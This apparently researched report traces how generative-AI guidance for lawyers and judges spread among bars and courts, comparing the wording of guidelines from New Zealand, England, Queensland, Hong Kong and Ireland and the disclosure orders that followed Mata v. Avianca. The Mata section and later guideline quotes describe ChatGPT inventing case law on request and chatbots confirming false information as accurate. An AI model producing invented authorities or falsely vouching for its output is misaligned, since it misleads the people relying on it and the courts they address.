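# How professional guidance on generative AI spreads among bar associations and courts

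## What guidance exists, and who can make it binding?

Since 2023, bar associations, courts, judicial councils and international bodies have published texts on how lawyers, litigants and judges may use generative AI, which is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces new text, images or other content on request. The texts range from a bar committee's advice to court rules that carry fines, and many share wording. Most address whether people must check the software's output before relying on it and whether they must tell the court that they used it. How much a text can require depends on who wrote it, because different institutions govern lawyers, court proceedings and judges, and their powers only partly overlap.

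### Fabricated citations and *Mata v. Avianca*

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2024) defines generative AI as AI that can create new content. A chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Legal citations follow a fixed format (party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court, a year), so a chatbot can produce a correctly formatted citation whether or not the case exists. A reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist is called a fabricated citation. A convincing one can be detected only by searching for the source. Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged such citations in 186 decisions by early July 2026, according to Tom Macintosh Zheng's *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (2026).

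In the best-known example, from the United States, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal trial court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that it missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries during international flights. Steven Schwartz, who was doing the legal work for Mata, wanted legal authority for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

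According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it produced an argument without cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", and "the chatbot complied by making them up". Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited.

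The judge gave heavy weight to what the two men did next. Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them. LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, then filed extracts, six of which ChatGPT had made up. One, *Varghese*, was presented as a federal appeals court decision. It began as a claim over one man's death, turned into another passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but said nothing. Neither lawyer told the court that ChatGPT was the source until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be punished. On 22 June Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and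 to every judge falsely named as having written one of the fake rulings.

Castel did not need a rule about AI to do this, and he saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. He cited the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process as an alternative ground.

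Rule 11 has a limit, though. When a judge raises the matter unprompted, as Castel did, the case law that bound him requires subjective bad faith, such as a lie or a deliberate refusal to learn what one strongly suspects, so sloppy research is not enough. Had the lawyers owned up in March or April, Castel wrote, "the record now would look quite different". If the opponent asks for the sanction, carelessness is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the paper. A lawyer who files invented cases, admits it at once and withdraws them may well avoid sanctions. A judge might order every lawyer to certify citations in advance partly to make sanctions harder to avoid this way.

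The legal news service Law360, in *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, called the incident "a catalyst for several judges to issue orders on AI". The publicity probably prompted more of this response than the ruling did. The Court of King's Bench of Manitoba, a Canadian trial court, issued a direction on 23 June 2023, one day after Castel's opinion, and the Supreme Court of Yukon followed three days later. Neither court is likely to have drafted its direction in response to such a recent ruling, but the press had already covered the incident.

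### Who governs whom

Lawyers answer first to the body that licenses them. In most American states that is the state's highest court, which adopts the rules of professional conduct and can suspend or disbar lawyers. Castel quoted New York's version of one such rule, which forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court.

Bar associations differ in power more than their names suggest. Lawyers must belong to a mandatory bar, such as the State Bar of California or the Florida Bar, to practise in that state. Both of these bars help their state supreme courts discipline lawyers. Lawyers can leave a voluntary bar, such as the American Bar Association (ABA) or the New York State Bar Association, without losing their licence. The ABA writes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, but the rules become binding in a state only when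 its court adopts them.

Other countries divide professional advice and discipline differently. In England and Wales, the Law Society and the Bar Council represent solicitors and barristers, while the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board license and discipline them. In Canada, provincial law societies and the Canadian Bar Association have both published advice on generative AI, according to *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, a survey by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission. Of the two, only the law societies can follow up their advice with disciplinary charges.

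Courts govern proceedings, so they have authority over litigants without a lawyer, witnesses and experts, whom no bar can reach. In the United States, a single judge can set rules through a standing order that applies to every case before that judge. Law360 noted in *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* that some federal district courts had two or three different AI orders from separate judges. In the same article, Paul Grimm, a retired judge, warned that lawyers who practise in several courts are more likely to make mistakes when the orders differ. The National Center for State Courts lists standing orders alongside local rules and statewide interim rules, so one lawyer may face all three.

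Elsewhere, the head of a court usually issues directions for the whole court. In Ireland, the presidents of two courts did this in 2026, according to the Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI*. Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice issued a single direction for civil cases at every level from the magistrates' courts to the Court of Appeal, but it does not cover tribunals.

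Judges and court staff have their own governing bodies, often judicial councils. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted a rule requiring each court to either ban generative AI for its staff and judges or adopt a policy on its use. For judges' own decision-making, the Council adopted a "standard", which is only a recommendation. Emily Sawicki found in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026) that most of the state's 58 superior courts have since decided to allow the technology. Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary surveyed the judicial branch in July 2024 before it issued guidelines. About 30% of respondents had used AI tools at work, and nearly 92% thought guidelines were necessary.

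A council with disciplinary power can go beyond advice. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary has opened a case against a judge who drafted a judgment with ChatGPT and forgot to delete his questions from it. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*, the official in charge of the case proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a €501 fine, the public prosecutor wanted the case closed, and the council's disciplinary commission had not yet decided.

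### Soft law and binding rules

Lawyers call a text soft law when it states how people should act but nobody can enforce it as it stands. Hardening means turning such a text into a rule with legal force. The main instruments differ as follows.

| Instrument | Author | Addressee | Legal force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics opinion | A bar association's ethics committee | Lawyers | Usually advisory; it interprets conduct rules that do bind | None of its own; discipline under the conduct rules |
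| Guidance | Bars, regulators, courts, judicial councils, international bodies | Lawyers, litigants, judges or staff | Usually none | Usually none |
| Standing order | One judge or one court | Everyone with a case before that judge or court | Binding in those cases | Costs, penalties, striking out the paper, referral for discipline |
| Practice direction | Usually a chief justice or court president | Everyone who takes part in the proceedings | Binding in the courts it covers | Rejected documents, excluded evidence, costs, referral to a regulator |
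| Court rule | A supreme court, rule committee or judicial council | Parties and lawyers, or the courts themselves | Binding | As above; under Rule 11, a penalty paid into court |
| Statute | A legislature | Whomever it names | Binding, and normally above court rules | Whatever it provides, such as fines or liability for costs |

The sanctions in the practice-direction row are Northern Ireland's, as reported in Irish Legal News's *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI*. Ireland's High Court threatens lawyers with similar sanctions, including personal costs orders and referral to the national legal regulator, according to The Journal's *Using AI in court?* Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure are an example of a court rule. They require every written argument to include a certificate that the authorities are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI.

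Statutes have played a small part so far. Castel considered a federal statute that lets courts charge lawyers for dragging out a case, but declined to use it because delay was not among the harms. The European Union's AI Act may matter more. According to the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, the Act will from December 2027 require an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights for high-risk systems, which could include some that courts use.

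A document's title is a poor indicator of whether it is binding. Singapore's Supreme Court issued a "guide" that requires court users to check AI output and lists costs orders among the consequences of ignoring it, but no court has to follow CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). In the CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by the Council of Europe's advisory body of judges, Albania describes CEPEJ's texts as recommended good practice and reports no domestic rules.

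Non-binding guidance can still count against a lawyer. Schwartz told Castel, "I just never thought it could be made up", and Castel noted that any warning a lawyer has received is relevant to a finding of bad faith. A bar's circular to all its members is weaker notice than a judge's warning in the case, but the same reasoning could apply to it. As more bars publish the warning, lawyers will find it harder to make Schwartz's excuse.

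Guidance usually becomes binding when a body with rule-making power adopts it. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, published recommendations on 29 October 2026. They went to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which can write them into the rules. The barrister John Keers observed in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction* (2026) that Northern Ireland had acted before England and Wales, and Dublin before Belfast.

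### A calendar, and a count

Most of the dates below come from the Victorian Law Reform Commission and from Eperoto, which keeps a worldwide list of guidance from courts, bars and arbitration bodies. Dates for some of the later texts come from court notices and press reports, including the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) and the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary* (2026).

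| Date | Body | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | Court of King's Bench of Manitoba | Practice direction: say how AI was used |
| 6 October 2023 | Three Alberta courts | Joint notice urging caution |
| November 2023 | State Bar of California | Practical guidance for lawyers |
| 7 December 2023 | Courts of New Zealand | Guidelines for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers |
| December 2023 | Federal Court of Canada | Notice requiring a declaration, reissued in May 2024 |
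| January 2024 | Florida Bar | Ethics opinion |
| 6 May 2024 | Supreme Court of Victoria | Guidelines for litigants |
| July 2024 | American Bar Association | Formal Opinion 512, an ethics opinion |
| August 2024 | UNESCO | Draft guidelines for courts and tribunals |
| 1 October 2024 | Supreme Court of Singapore | Guide for court users |
| 21 November 2024 | Supreme Court of New South Wales | Practice note, in force 3 February 2025 |
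| 14 February 2025 | Caribbean Court of Justice | Practice direction |
| 18 July 2025 | Judicial Council of California | Rule 10.430, on courts' own use |
| 19 July 2025 | High Court of Kerala, India | Binding policy for the district judiciary |
| 4–5 December 2025 | CEPEJ | Guidelines for courts |
| 28 January 2026 | General Council of the Judiciary, Spain | Instruction to judges |
| 29 May 2026 | Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | Practice direction |
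| 7 July 2026 | Chief Justice of Trinidad and Tobago | Practice direction |
| 1 September 2026 | High Court and Court of Appeal, Ireland | Practice directions enter into force |
| 23 November 2026 | Lady Chief Justice of Northern Ireland | Practice Direction 06/2026, in force 6 January 2027 |

UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 44% of judicial operators already used AI tools at work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

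The number of jurisdictions that now have a text depends on what one counts. The Victorian Law Reform Commission covers 15 outside Australia, plus four regional or international bodies. Eperoto lists at least 17 countries and territories, a few of them only because an arbitration institution there has acted. Combining the two lists with Australia and the 2026 texts in the calendar gives at least 23 jurisdictions where a court, a bar or a justice ministry has published something, counting England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland as three. The European judges' survey drew replies from 39 countries, but a reply does not mean that a country has a rule, as Albania's shows.

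Of the 249 Canadian courts and tribunals that Macintosh Zheng searched in July 2026, only 82 had rules or guidance on AI for the people who appear before them. For the United States, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* tags 357 entries as advising caution, 145 as requiring disclosure or verification and five as prohibiting AI. Those entries mix rulings in single cases with standing orders, so the counts reflect how often American judges have addressed AI but are a poor guide to how many courts have a rule.

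## How can one tell who copied whom?

The Courts of New Zealand published advice for judges, *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023), on 7 December. The Judiciary of England and Wales published its own, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023), on 12 December. Both have seven numbered headings, of which two are identical and most of the others are similar. Committees of senior judges do not usually write and approve such a document in five days, so if one group copied the other, it must have seen the other's work before publication. Both groups may instead have used the same third text, or judges with similar duties may have arrived at similar advice.

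### Evidence of copying and rival explanations

The simplest evidence is an acknowledgement. The Hong Kong Judiciary told the city's legislature in a 2024 paper, *Latest Developments of the Judiciary's Use of Technology in Court Operations*, that the drafters of Hong Kong's guidelines for judges referred to similar texts from England, New Zealand, Canada and mainland China. A footnote in the guidelines lists these texts with their dates and web links, along with two documents from Hong Kong government offices. Few courts are this open about their sources. Even a full citation proves only that the drafters knew of a document, because a committee may read a foreign text and take nothing from it.

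Dated drafts can show that a phrase existed before another court published it. Courts seldom release drafts, but the people they consult sometimes publish comments that can reveal what a draft contained.

Identical wording is common, but it is weaker evidence of copying when there were fewer other ways to say the same thing. Lawyers in every country discussed here must not mislead a court, and judges must protect private information, so any sensible guide will tell its readers to check citations and keep confidential information out of public chatbots. Independent drafters would give the same advice, often in similar words.

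Shared oddities are better evidence of copying than ordinary similarities. Scholars who reconstruct a lost original from handwritten copies look for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. In court guidance, such oddities might include a strange order of items, a fact that soon went out of date, or a paragraph under the wrong heading.

Courts that use the same wording may have taken it from a common source rather than from each other. Courts in New Zealand, England and Queensland all define AI using the phrase "computer systems able to perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence". Oxford dictionaries have long defined it in the same words, so any of the three courts could have taken the phrase from there.

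### Three guides with seven headings

Queensland Courts' *The Use of Generative AI*, the Australian state's guidelines for its judges, also has seven headings. The current version dates from 15 September 2025.

| No. | New Zealand, 7 December 2023 | England and Wales, 12 December 2023 | Queensland, 15 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand GenAI and its limitations | Understand AI and its applications | Understand AI and its limitations |
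| 2 | Uphold confidentiality, suppression, and privacy | Uphold confidentiality and privacy | Uphold confidentiality, suppression, and privacy |
| 3 | Ensure accountability and accuracy | Ensure accountability and accuracy | Ensure accountability and accuracy |
| 4 | Be aware of ethical issues | Be aware of bias | Be aware of ethical issues |
| 5 | Maintain security | Maintain security | Maintain security |
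| 6 | Disclosing GenAI use | Take Responsibility | Take responsibility |
| 7 | Be aware of GenAI use by others | Be aware that court/tribunal users may have used AI tools | Be aware that court users may have used AI tools |

Queensland's second and fourth headings match New Zealand's, its sixth matches England's, and its seventh differs from England's only in omitting the word "tribunal". Its first combines England's "Understand AI" with New Zealand's "and its limitations". Someone with only one of the two earlier documents could not easily have produced this list.

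The clearest sign of copying between New Zealand and England is a remark about chat history, a chatbot's record of past conversations. Both judiciaries advise judges to switch it off where they can, and both describe this setting as "currently available in ChatGPT and Google Bard but not yet in Bing Chat". (Bard and Bing Chat were Google's and Microsoft's chatbots at the time.) The advice and the remark use the same 30 words in both documents, although New Zealand put the remark in a footnote and England put it in the main text. No professional duty requires a comment on which products had the setting at that moment. Two committees working separately are unlikely to have named the same products in the same order and both suggested that Microsoft would add the setting later. A shared technical adviser could have supplied the passage to both, but that would not explain the other matches.

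One of those is the list of signs that a litigant has used a chatbot. New Zealand lists five "red flags":

1. American spelling or overseas cases
2. Persuasive writing that turns out to contain obvious errors
3. Cases that do not sound familiar
4. Parties who cite different bodies of case law on the same issue
5. Submissions that do not fit the judge's general understanding of the law

England's list has the same five items in the order 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, so somebody moved two items from one end to the other. The passage on persuasive but faulty submissions even has the same aside in brackets, "(superficially at least)".

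Later editing can erase this kind of evidence, so comparing only today's versions of the English and Queensland guidance would miss the best clue. The Judiciary of England and Wales replaced its 2023 text in April 2025 and again that October. The October version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), mentions ChatGPT, Google Gemini and "some other chatbots" in its remark on chat history, and it has six headings instead of seven because security now falls under responsibility. Queensland kept the advice on chat history but left out the product names.

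### How Queensland combined two sources

Queensland's drafters mixed the two earlier texts within sections and sometimes within a sentence.

| Passage | New Zealand | England and Wales | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using work devices | "to access AI chatbots" | "to access AI tools" | Same as New Zealand |
| Why a paid subscription is better | "generally more-secure", though risks remain | "identified as generally more secure than non-paid" | Same as England |
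| Wrong information | "on the law" | "regarding the law" | Same as England |
| What users' questions are exposed to | Some chatbots "can remember every question" | Current public chatbots "remember every question" | Current public chatbots "can remember every question" |
| What generative AI does | "enables users to quickly generate new content" | "generates new content", including "computer code" | "enables users to generate new content", including "computer code" |

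Queensland's security section shows this best. Its advice to use work devices ends the same way as New Zealand's, and its reason for preferring a paid subscription matches England's word for word. Elsewhere, Queensland took its account of how chatbots work largely from New Zealand's FAQ, and its warning that AI is "a poor way of conducting research" into unfamiliar matters from England.

The date of this mixing is less certain than the document suggests. The last page of Queensland's guidelines for judges records a first issue on 13 May 2024 and a revision on 15 September 2025. But the law firm McCullough Robertson, in *New guidelines and practice directions to combat generative artificial intelligence hallucinations* (2025), treated them as newly released and gave the May 2024 date only to a separate guide for non-lawyers. The Queensland Courts web page *Use of generative AI*, which links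 to both guides, also marks only the non-lawyers' guide as updated. Perhaps the courts did not publicise an earlier version for judges, or perhaps someone copied the version history from the other guide by mistake.

Some of New Zealand's wording had reached Queensland by 2024. Eccleston, in *AI warning from Queensland Chief Justice*, reported that Helen Bowskill, the state's Chief Justice, said in a conference speech that year that language models "predict the probability of the next best word in a sentence given the context". The same phrase appears in both New Zealand's and Queensland's guidelines.

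### A similarity score, by hand

Counting gives a firmer comparison than a general impression. One common method breaks each sentence into every run of three consecutive words, then divides the number of runs that both sentences contain by the number of distinct runs found in either. If A and B are the two sets of runs, the score is:

score = (runs in both A and B) ÷ (distinct runs in A or B)

This ratio, called the Jaccard index, ranges from 0, for no shared runs, to 1, for identical sets. For the figures here, capitals do not matter and every punctuation mark counts as a space.

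New Zealand's line is "Use work devices (rather than personal devices) to access AI chatbots". The English line is the same except that it ends in "AI tools". Each has 11 words and therefore nine runs of three. Eight runs appear in both:

- use work devices
- work devices rather
- devices rather than
- rather than personal
- than personal devices
- personal devices to
- devices to access
- to access AI

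Each line also has one run that the other lacks, "access AI chatbots" in New Zealand's and "access AI tools" in England's. The two lines therefore contain ten distinct runs and share eight of them, so the score is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

| Clause | Texts compared | Shared runs | Distinct runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work devices | New Zealand and England | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Work devices | New Zealand and Queensland | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
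| Work devices | England and Queensland | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Reason for paid subscriptions | New Zealand and Queensland | 1 | 23 | 0.04 |
| Reason for paid subscriptions | England and Queensland | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Lawyers' duty to be accurate | New Zealand and England | 5 | 37 | 0.14 |

The scores confirm that Queensland's drafters used New Zealand's line on devices and England's on subscriptions. They are less useful as a general test of copying. The last row compares two sentences about lawyers' duty to give the court accurate material. Its low score could mean that two people wrote the sentences separately, or that one heavily edited the other's.

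The score is also unstable for short clauses. England's change of "chatbots" to "tools" breaks only one run because the word comes last. The same change in the middle of the line would break three runs and lower the score to 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. It therefore makes more sense to ask which of two possible sources is closer to a clause than to set a score above which a text counts as copied.

### Did England copy New Zealand?

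The score is the same whichever text comes first, so it cannot show who copied whom. The best evidence of that is a letter dated 14 October 2023, almost two months before either judiciary published its guidance. In it, Bennett Moses and Walsh (2023), professors of law and of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney, commented on each guideline in New Zealand's draft.

The guideline numbers in their comments match the final New Zealand text. They discussed putting non-public information into chatbots under Guideline 2, accuracy under 3, "Ethical issues" under 4, security under 5 and judges' disclosure of their own AI use under 6. They did not comment on a seventh guideline for judges, so the letter shows that at least six of the seven existed. By mid-October, New Zealand already had most of the structure that England published in December.

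The professors also questioned the security advice. They could not see why work devices were better than personal ones, and they thought the advice on security breaches applied to any IT system and seemed "out of place". New Zealand kept both pieces of advice, England published them two months later, and Queensland still had them in 2025. Any court's IT department might well have asked for something similar, so the shared advice alone is weak evidence of copying. But New Zealand had its own source. The Courts of New Zealand explained that the guidelines included suggestions from a security and privacy review of generative AI that the Ministry of Justice had just completed for the courts.

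New Zealand also had a known channel to England. In a 2023 media release, *Judiciary publishes guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence*, the Courts of New Zealand reported that the judiciary sought comments from more than 400 interested parties and shared the draft with judiciaries in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Singapore. The advisory group behind the draft was formed in late April 2023, before the ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*.

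If the English group worked from that draft, its text should lack whatever New Zealand added after the consultation. Three likely additions are missing from the English text.

Bennett Moses and Walsh suggested a warning that "chatbots can respond that information is accurate when it is not", so that judges would not check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. New Zealand's final text has a warning that chatbots may "confirm that information is accurate if asked, even when it is not". England's list of AI errors has New Zealand's other three items but not this one.

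The professors raised the copying of other people's copyrighted works under the guideline on confidentiality. New Zealand's final text has a copyright point at the end of its confidentiality section, where few drafters would think to put it. England's guidance has no copyright point.

The professors objected to the draft's main advice on entering non-public information into AI tools, because some of that information might be harmless. New Zealand's final advice begins "Generally, you should not", while England's is an unqualified "Do not".

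This evidence is consistent with the English text being based on the October draft, but does not prove it. Any of the 400 other parties might have prompted the same changes, and the English group might have cut what it did not want. Queensland's guidelines show that drafters can omit material that was available to them. New Zealand's final text had been public since 2023, yet Queensland's guidelines have no warning about false confirmation either, because the drafters followed the English list of errors in that passage.

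Two details also point the other way. The professors wanted the fourth guideline titled "Bias and misinformation". New Zealand kept "ethical issues", whereas England chose "Be aware of bias". The professors also noted that courts might soon run their own secure chatbots. England limited its ban to "a public AI chatbot", while New Zealand's main advice covers any "AI chatbot". England may have made both choices independently, since its fourth section is only about bias. Still, on these points the English text is closer to the professors' advice than the New Zealand text they were commenting on.

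Neither judiciary's documents settle the question. The English guidance names no foreign model, and its 2025 versions mention only the earlier English ones. According to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*, a "cross-jurisdictional judicial group" produced the guidance. English judges normally use "jurisdictions" for branches of their own system, such as crime, family and civil, so the phrase probably does not refer to other countries. In the Courts of New Zealand's *Planning for the future*, part of the Chief Justice's report on 2023, the judiciary wrote that New Zealand appeared to be the first country to publish such guidance and that others had "followed suit". This claim is about the order of publication, and it is true only of guidelines of this kind, because Manitoba had issued its practice direction six months earlier.

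The English group most likely had New Zealand's draft and built on it, perhaps sending suggestions back. This exchange makes it impossible to tell who copied some sentences from whom without seeing the draft itself or the English group's working papers. The professors did not mention the remark about Bing Chat, for example, so it may have been in New Zealand's October draft or may have come from London during the consultation. The headings and the material on work devices are more likely to have come from New Zealand, because the October letter shows that both were already in its draft.

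### What each court changed

The section on bias shows how a court can keep a foreign sentence but replace the local handbook it cites. New Zealand noted that chatbots generally do not account for the country's cultural context or for the values and practices of Māori and Pasifika, its indigenous and Pacific Island communities. It then said judges "may be assisted by reference to" *Kia Mana te Tangata*, a New Zealand handbook on judging people in context. England said judges "may be particularly assisted by reference to" the *Equal Treatment Bench Book*, the English judiciary's guide to fair treatment in court. Queensland kept England's sentence about correcting for bias, left out the reference to the handbook, and went on to discuss copyright and plagiarism.

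"Suppression" in the second heading refers to court orders that forbid publishing names or evidence. The term is standard in New Zealand and Australia, while English lawyers usually say "reporting restrictions". Queensland's heading includes the word and England's does not, which makes sense if each court kept the terms its own judges would recognise.

Other edits changed how strict the advice was. English judges may need "at times" to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and confirm that they have checked AI-generated research. In Queensland, lawyers "should be required to confirm" that they have done so. England also told its judges that they are "not generally obliged" to describe the research behind a judgment. Queensland left that out but used the next part of the passage, on AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool", and added that any use must fit a list of judicial values,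 including open justice and procedural fairness.

New Zealand and England only advised against using AI for legal analysis. Queensland's most important addition was a bar on using it for decisions or for developing or preparing reasons. Bowskill had made the same point in 2024, and described herself as "sceptical if not completely opposed" to AI making substantive legal decisions. The bar therefore reflected a local view, but much of its wording came from Victoria. TheLawyerMag's *Victorian, Queensland Supreme Courts publish guidelines for AI use* quoted the Supreme Court of Victoria's statement that AI "is not presently used" to make decisions, "nor used to develop or prepare reasons" for them. Queensland turned this description of current practice into a prohibition by saying that AI tools "should not be used" for those purposes. The two full clauses, from "AI" to "reasons for decision",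 share 11 of 20 distinct runs, a score of 0.55.

The texts have continued to diverge. England has revised its guidance twice, while *Supreme Court issues warning on AI use*, the New Zealand law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts' note on a later case, still presents the December 2023 guidelines as the country's formal guidance.

### Hong Kong and Ireland

Hong Kong's drafters named their sources, so their July 2024 guidelines are a useful check on the method. The guidelines look independent at first sight because their principles have letters instead of numbers, and the first is a rule against delegating judicial functions to AI, which is not a heading in New Zealand's or England's guidance. They also have two short "guiding rules", one on what judges enter into a chatbot and one on what they use from its output.

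Hong Kong's wording points to two of the courts it had already credited. It also shows which passages came from which court, a detail the footnote omits. Hong Kong's list of AI errors uses England's phrase "regarding the law", followed by New Zealand's warning about false confirmation with the word "the" added. Hong Kong's version of that warning shares 8 of 13 distinct runs with New Zealand's, a score of 0.62. Its sentence on lawyers' duties puts New Zealand's aside "(however generated)" next to England's phrase "accurate and appropriate".

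The local material is easy to spot: the city's privacy law, a warning about untrusted Wi-Fi, and legal translation as a possible use, which matters in a system that works in both Chinese and English. MLex's *Hong Kong's judiciary to consult legal profession on AI guidelines* (2026) reports that these guidelines were still in force in April 2026, when the judiciary was drafting a separate text for lawyers and court users.

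Ireland's guidelines appeared in November 2025, though a committee set up by the Chief Justice had drafted them in the summer of 2024. Irish Legal News reported in *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks* that they "closely mirror" the English guidance. Brian Barry, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, told the outlet that they draw extensively on it. Some passages support this. For example, where lawyers use AI responsibly, the Irish committee and the English group both saw "no reason why a legal representative ought to refer to its use", depending on the context.

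But much of the Irish wording matches New Zealand's. Ireland calls the warning signs "red flags", as New Zealand does and England does not. Its reference to accidental disclosure of "private, confidential, suppressed or privileged information" matches New Zealand's list, where England has only "confidential or private information". According to Pinsent Masons' *Ireland's Judicial Council publishes AI guidelines*, the Irish guidance also makes judges responsible for complying with copyright law, as New Zealand's did in 2023 and England's did not. Gazette.ie's *Guidelines set out AI 'red flags' for judges* (2025) reported a warning, almost the same as New Zealand's, that AI can fabricate images, audio, video and other media that parties could present as evidence.

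According to the Irish text, people without a lawyer "will often not have the skills or training" to verify what a chatbot tells them. From "will often" to "provided", this clause shares 9 of 15 distinct runs with New Zealand's, a score of 0.60, but only 2 of 19 (0.11) with England's, in which litigants "rarely have the skills". The committee evidently used New Zealand's guidelines, or some text based on them, as well as England's. Press reports and expert opinion identified only the English source, probably because England is the model that Irish lawyers know best.

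Neither country is a clear example of shared ideas without shared wording. The Courts Service of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings*, which is for court users and not for judges, is a better one. It warns that AI may "confirm something is true when it is not". The UNSW professors put the same idea to New Zealand in 2023, but the Irish clause shares only 2 of 14 distinct runs with New Zealand's, a score of 0.14. The Courts Service may have simplified an earlier court's sentence for the public, or noticed the problem while using a chatbot. Similarly, the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* (2024) treat submissions that "diverge from your general understanding" of the law as a warning sign, where England and New Zealand have "do not accord with". Wording alone cannot distinguish a careful paraphrase from independent drafting in either case.

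## Must lawyers disclose their use of AI?

Courts largely agree that whoever signs a document must check anything AI produced for it, but they disagree about whether the signer must also tell the court that AI was used. Many American judges and a few Canadian courts want a disclosure with every filing written with AI's help. New Zealand and Singapore expect filers to disclose AI use only if a court asks. Illinois and New York have adopted policies against requiring disclosure, reasoning that lawyers must check their work anyway.

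### Starr's certificate

Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, issued the first American standing order on AI in court filings on 30 May 2023, three days after The New York Times reported the *Mata* case. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reprints its main passage. Everyone who appeared before Starr had to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human being would check whatever it drafted "using print reporters or traditional legal databases" (print reporters are bound volumes of published decisions). Starr would strike filings from anyone without a certificate. A party who thought a particular tool accurate enough for legal briefs could ask permission to rely on it.

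*Federal Courtrooms Start Mandating Disclosure Regarding the Use of AI* (2023), by the law firm Akin, summarised his reasons: chatbots invent material and can be biased, and neither they nor their makers "swear an oath", as lawyers do.

Starr rewrote the text almost at once. The version that Courthouse News quoted applied only to attorneys, who had to certify that AI had drafted no part of "the filing" or that a human had checked it. The later version, which appears in the National Law Review's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become the Norm in Legal Filings?*, also covered people without a lawyer, and it required everyone to file the certificate with their notice of appearance, the paper by which someone formally joins a case. Lawyers therefore signed a promise about future filings before they had written any. This spared them a new certificate for every motion, but it also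 removed the reminder at the time of filing, when it would probably do the most good.

The *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas joins the two promises with "or" and has no box to tick. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT every day signs the same sentence as one who has never opened it, so the judge does not learn who uses AI. In effect, the order requires verification and a signature. Commentators nevertheless treated it as a disclosure rule, and Akin did so in the title of its piece.

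### The orders that followed

Other judges soon required actual disclosure. Within ten days of Starr's order, Michael Baylson in Philadelphia, Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago and Stephen Vaden of the federal Court of International Trade in New York had each issued a different rule. Two Canadian courts required disclosure the same month.

| Judge or court | Date | Software covered | What the filer must state |
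|---|---|---|---|
| Starr | 30 May 2023 | Generative AI | Either no AI drafting or human checking, without saying which |
| Baylson | 6 June 2023 | Any AI | Any use of AI in the filing, and the accuracy of every citation |
| Fuentes | 8 June 2023 | Generative AI for research or drafting | The tool and how the filer used it |
| Vaden | 8 June 2023 | Generative AI that responds to ordinary-language prompts | The program, the passages it drafted, and that no confidential business information leaked |
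| Court of King's Bench of Manitoba | 23 June 2023 | Any AI | How the filer used AI |
| Supreme Court of Yukon | 26 June 2023 | Any AI platform, for research or submissions | The tool and its purpose |
| Federal Court of Canada | May 2024 version | AI that generates new content | That AI generated content in the document |

Unlike the others, Vaden was worried about confidentiality. He wrote that generative AI programs made it harder for his court to protect companies' secrets, and he invited the other parties to seek any relief the disclosed facts justified. A lawyer could meet all of Baylson's requirements even after pasting a rival company's prices into a public chatbot.

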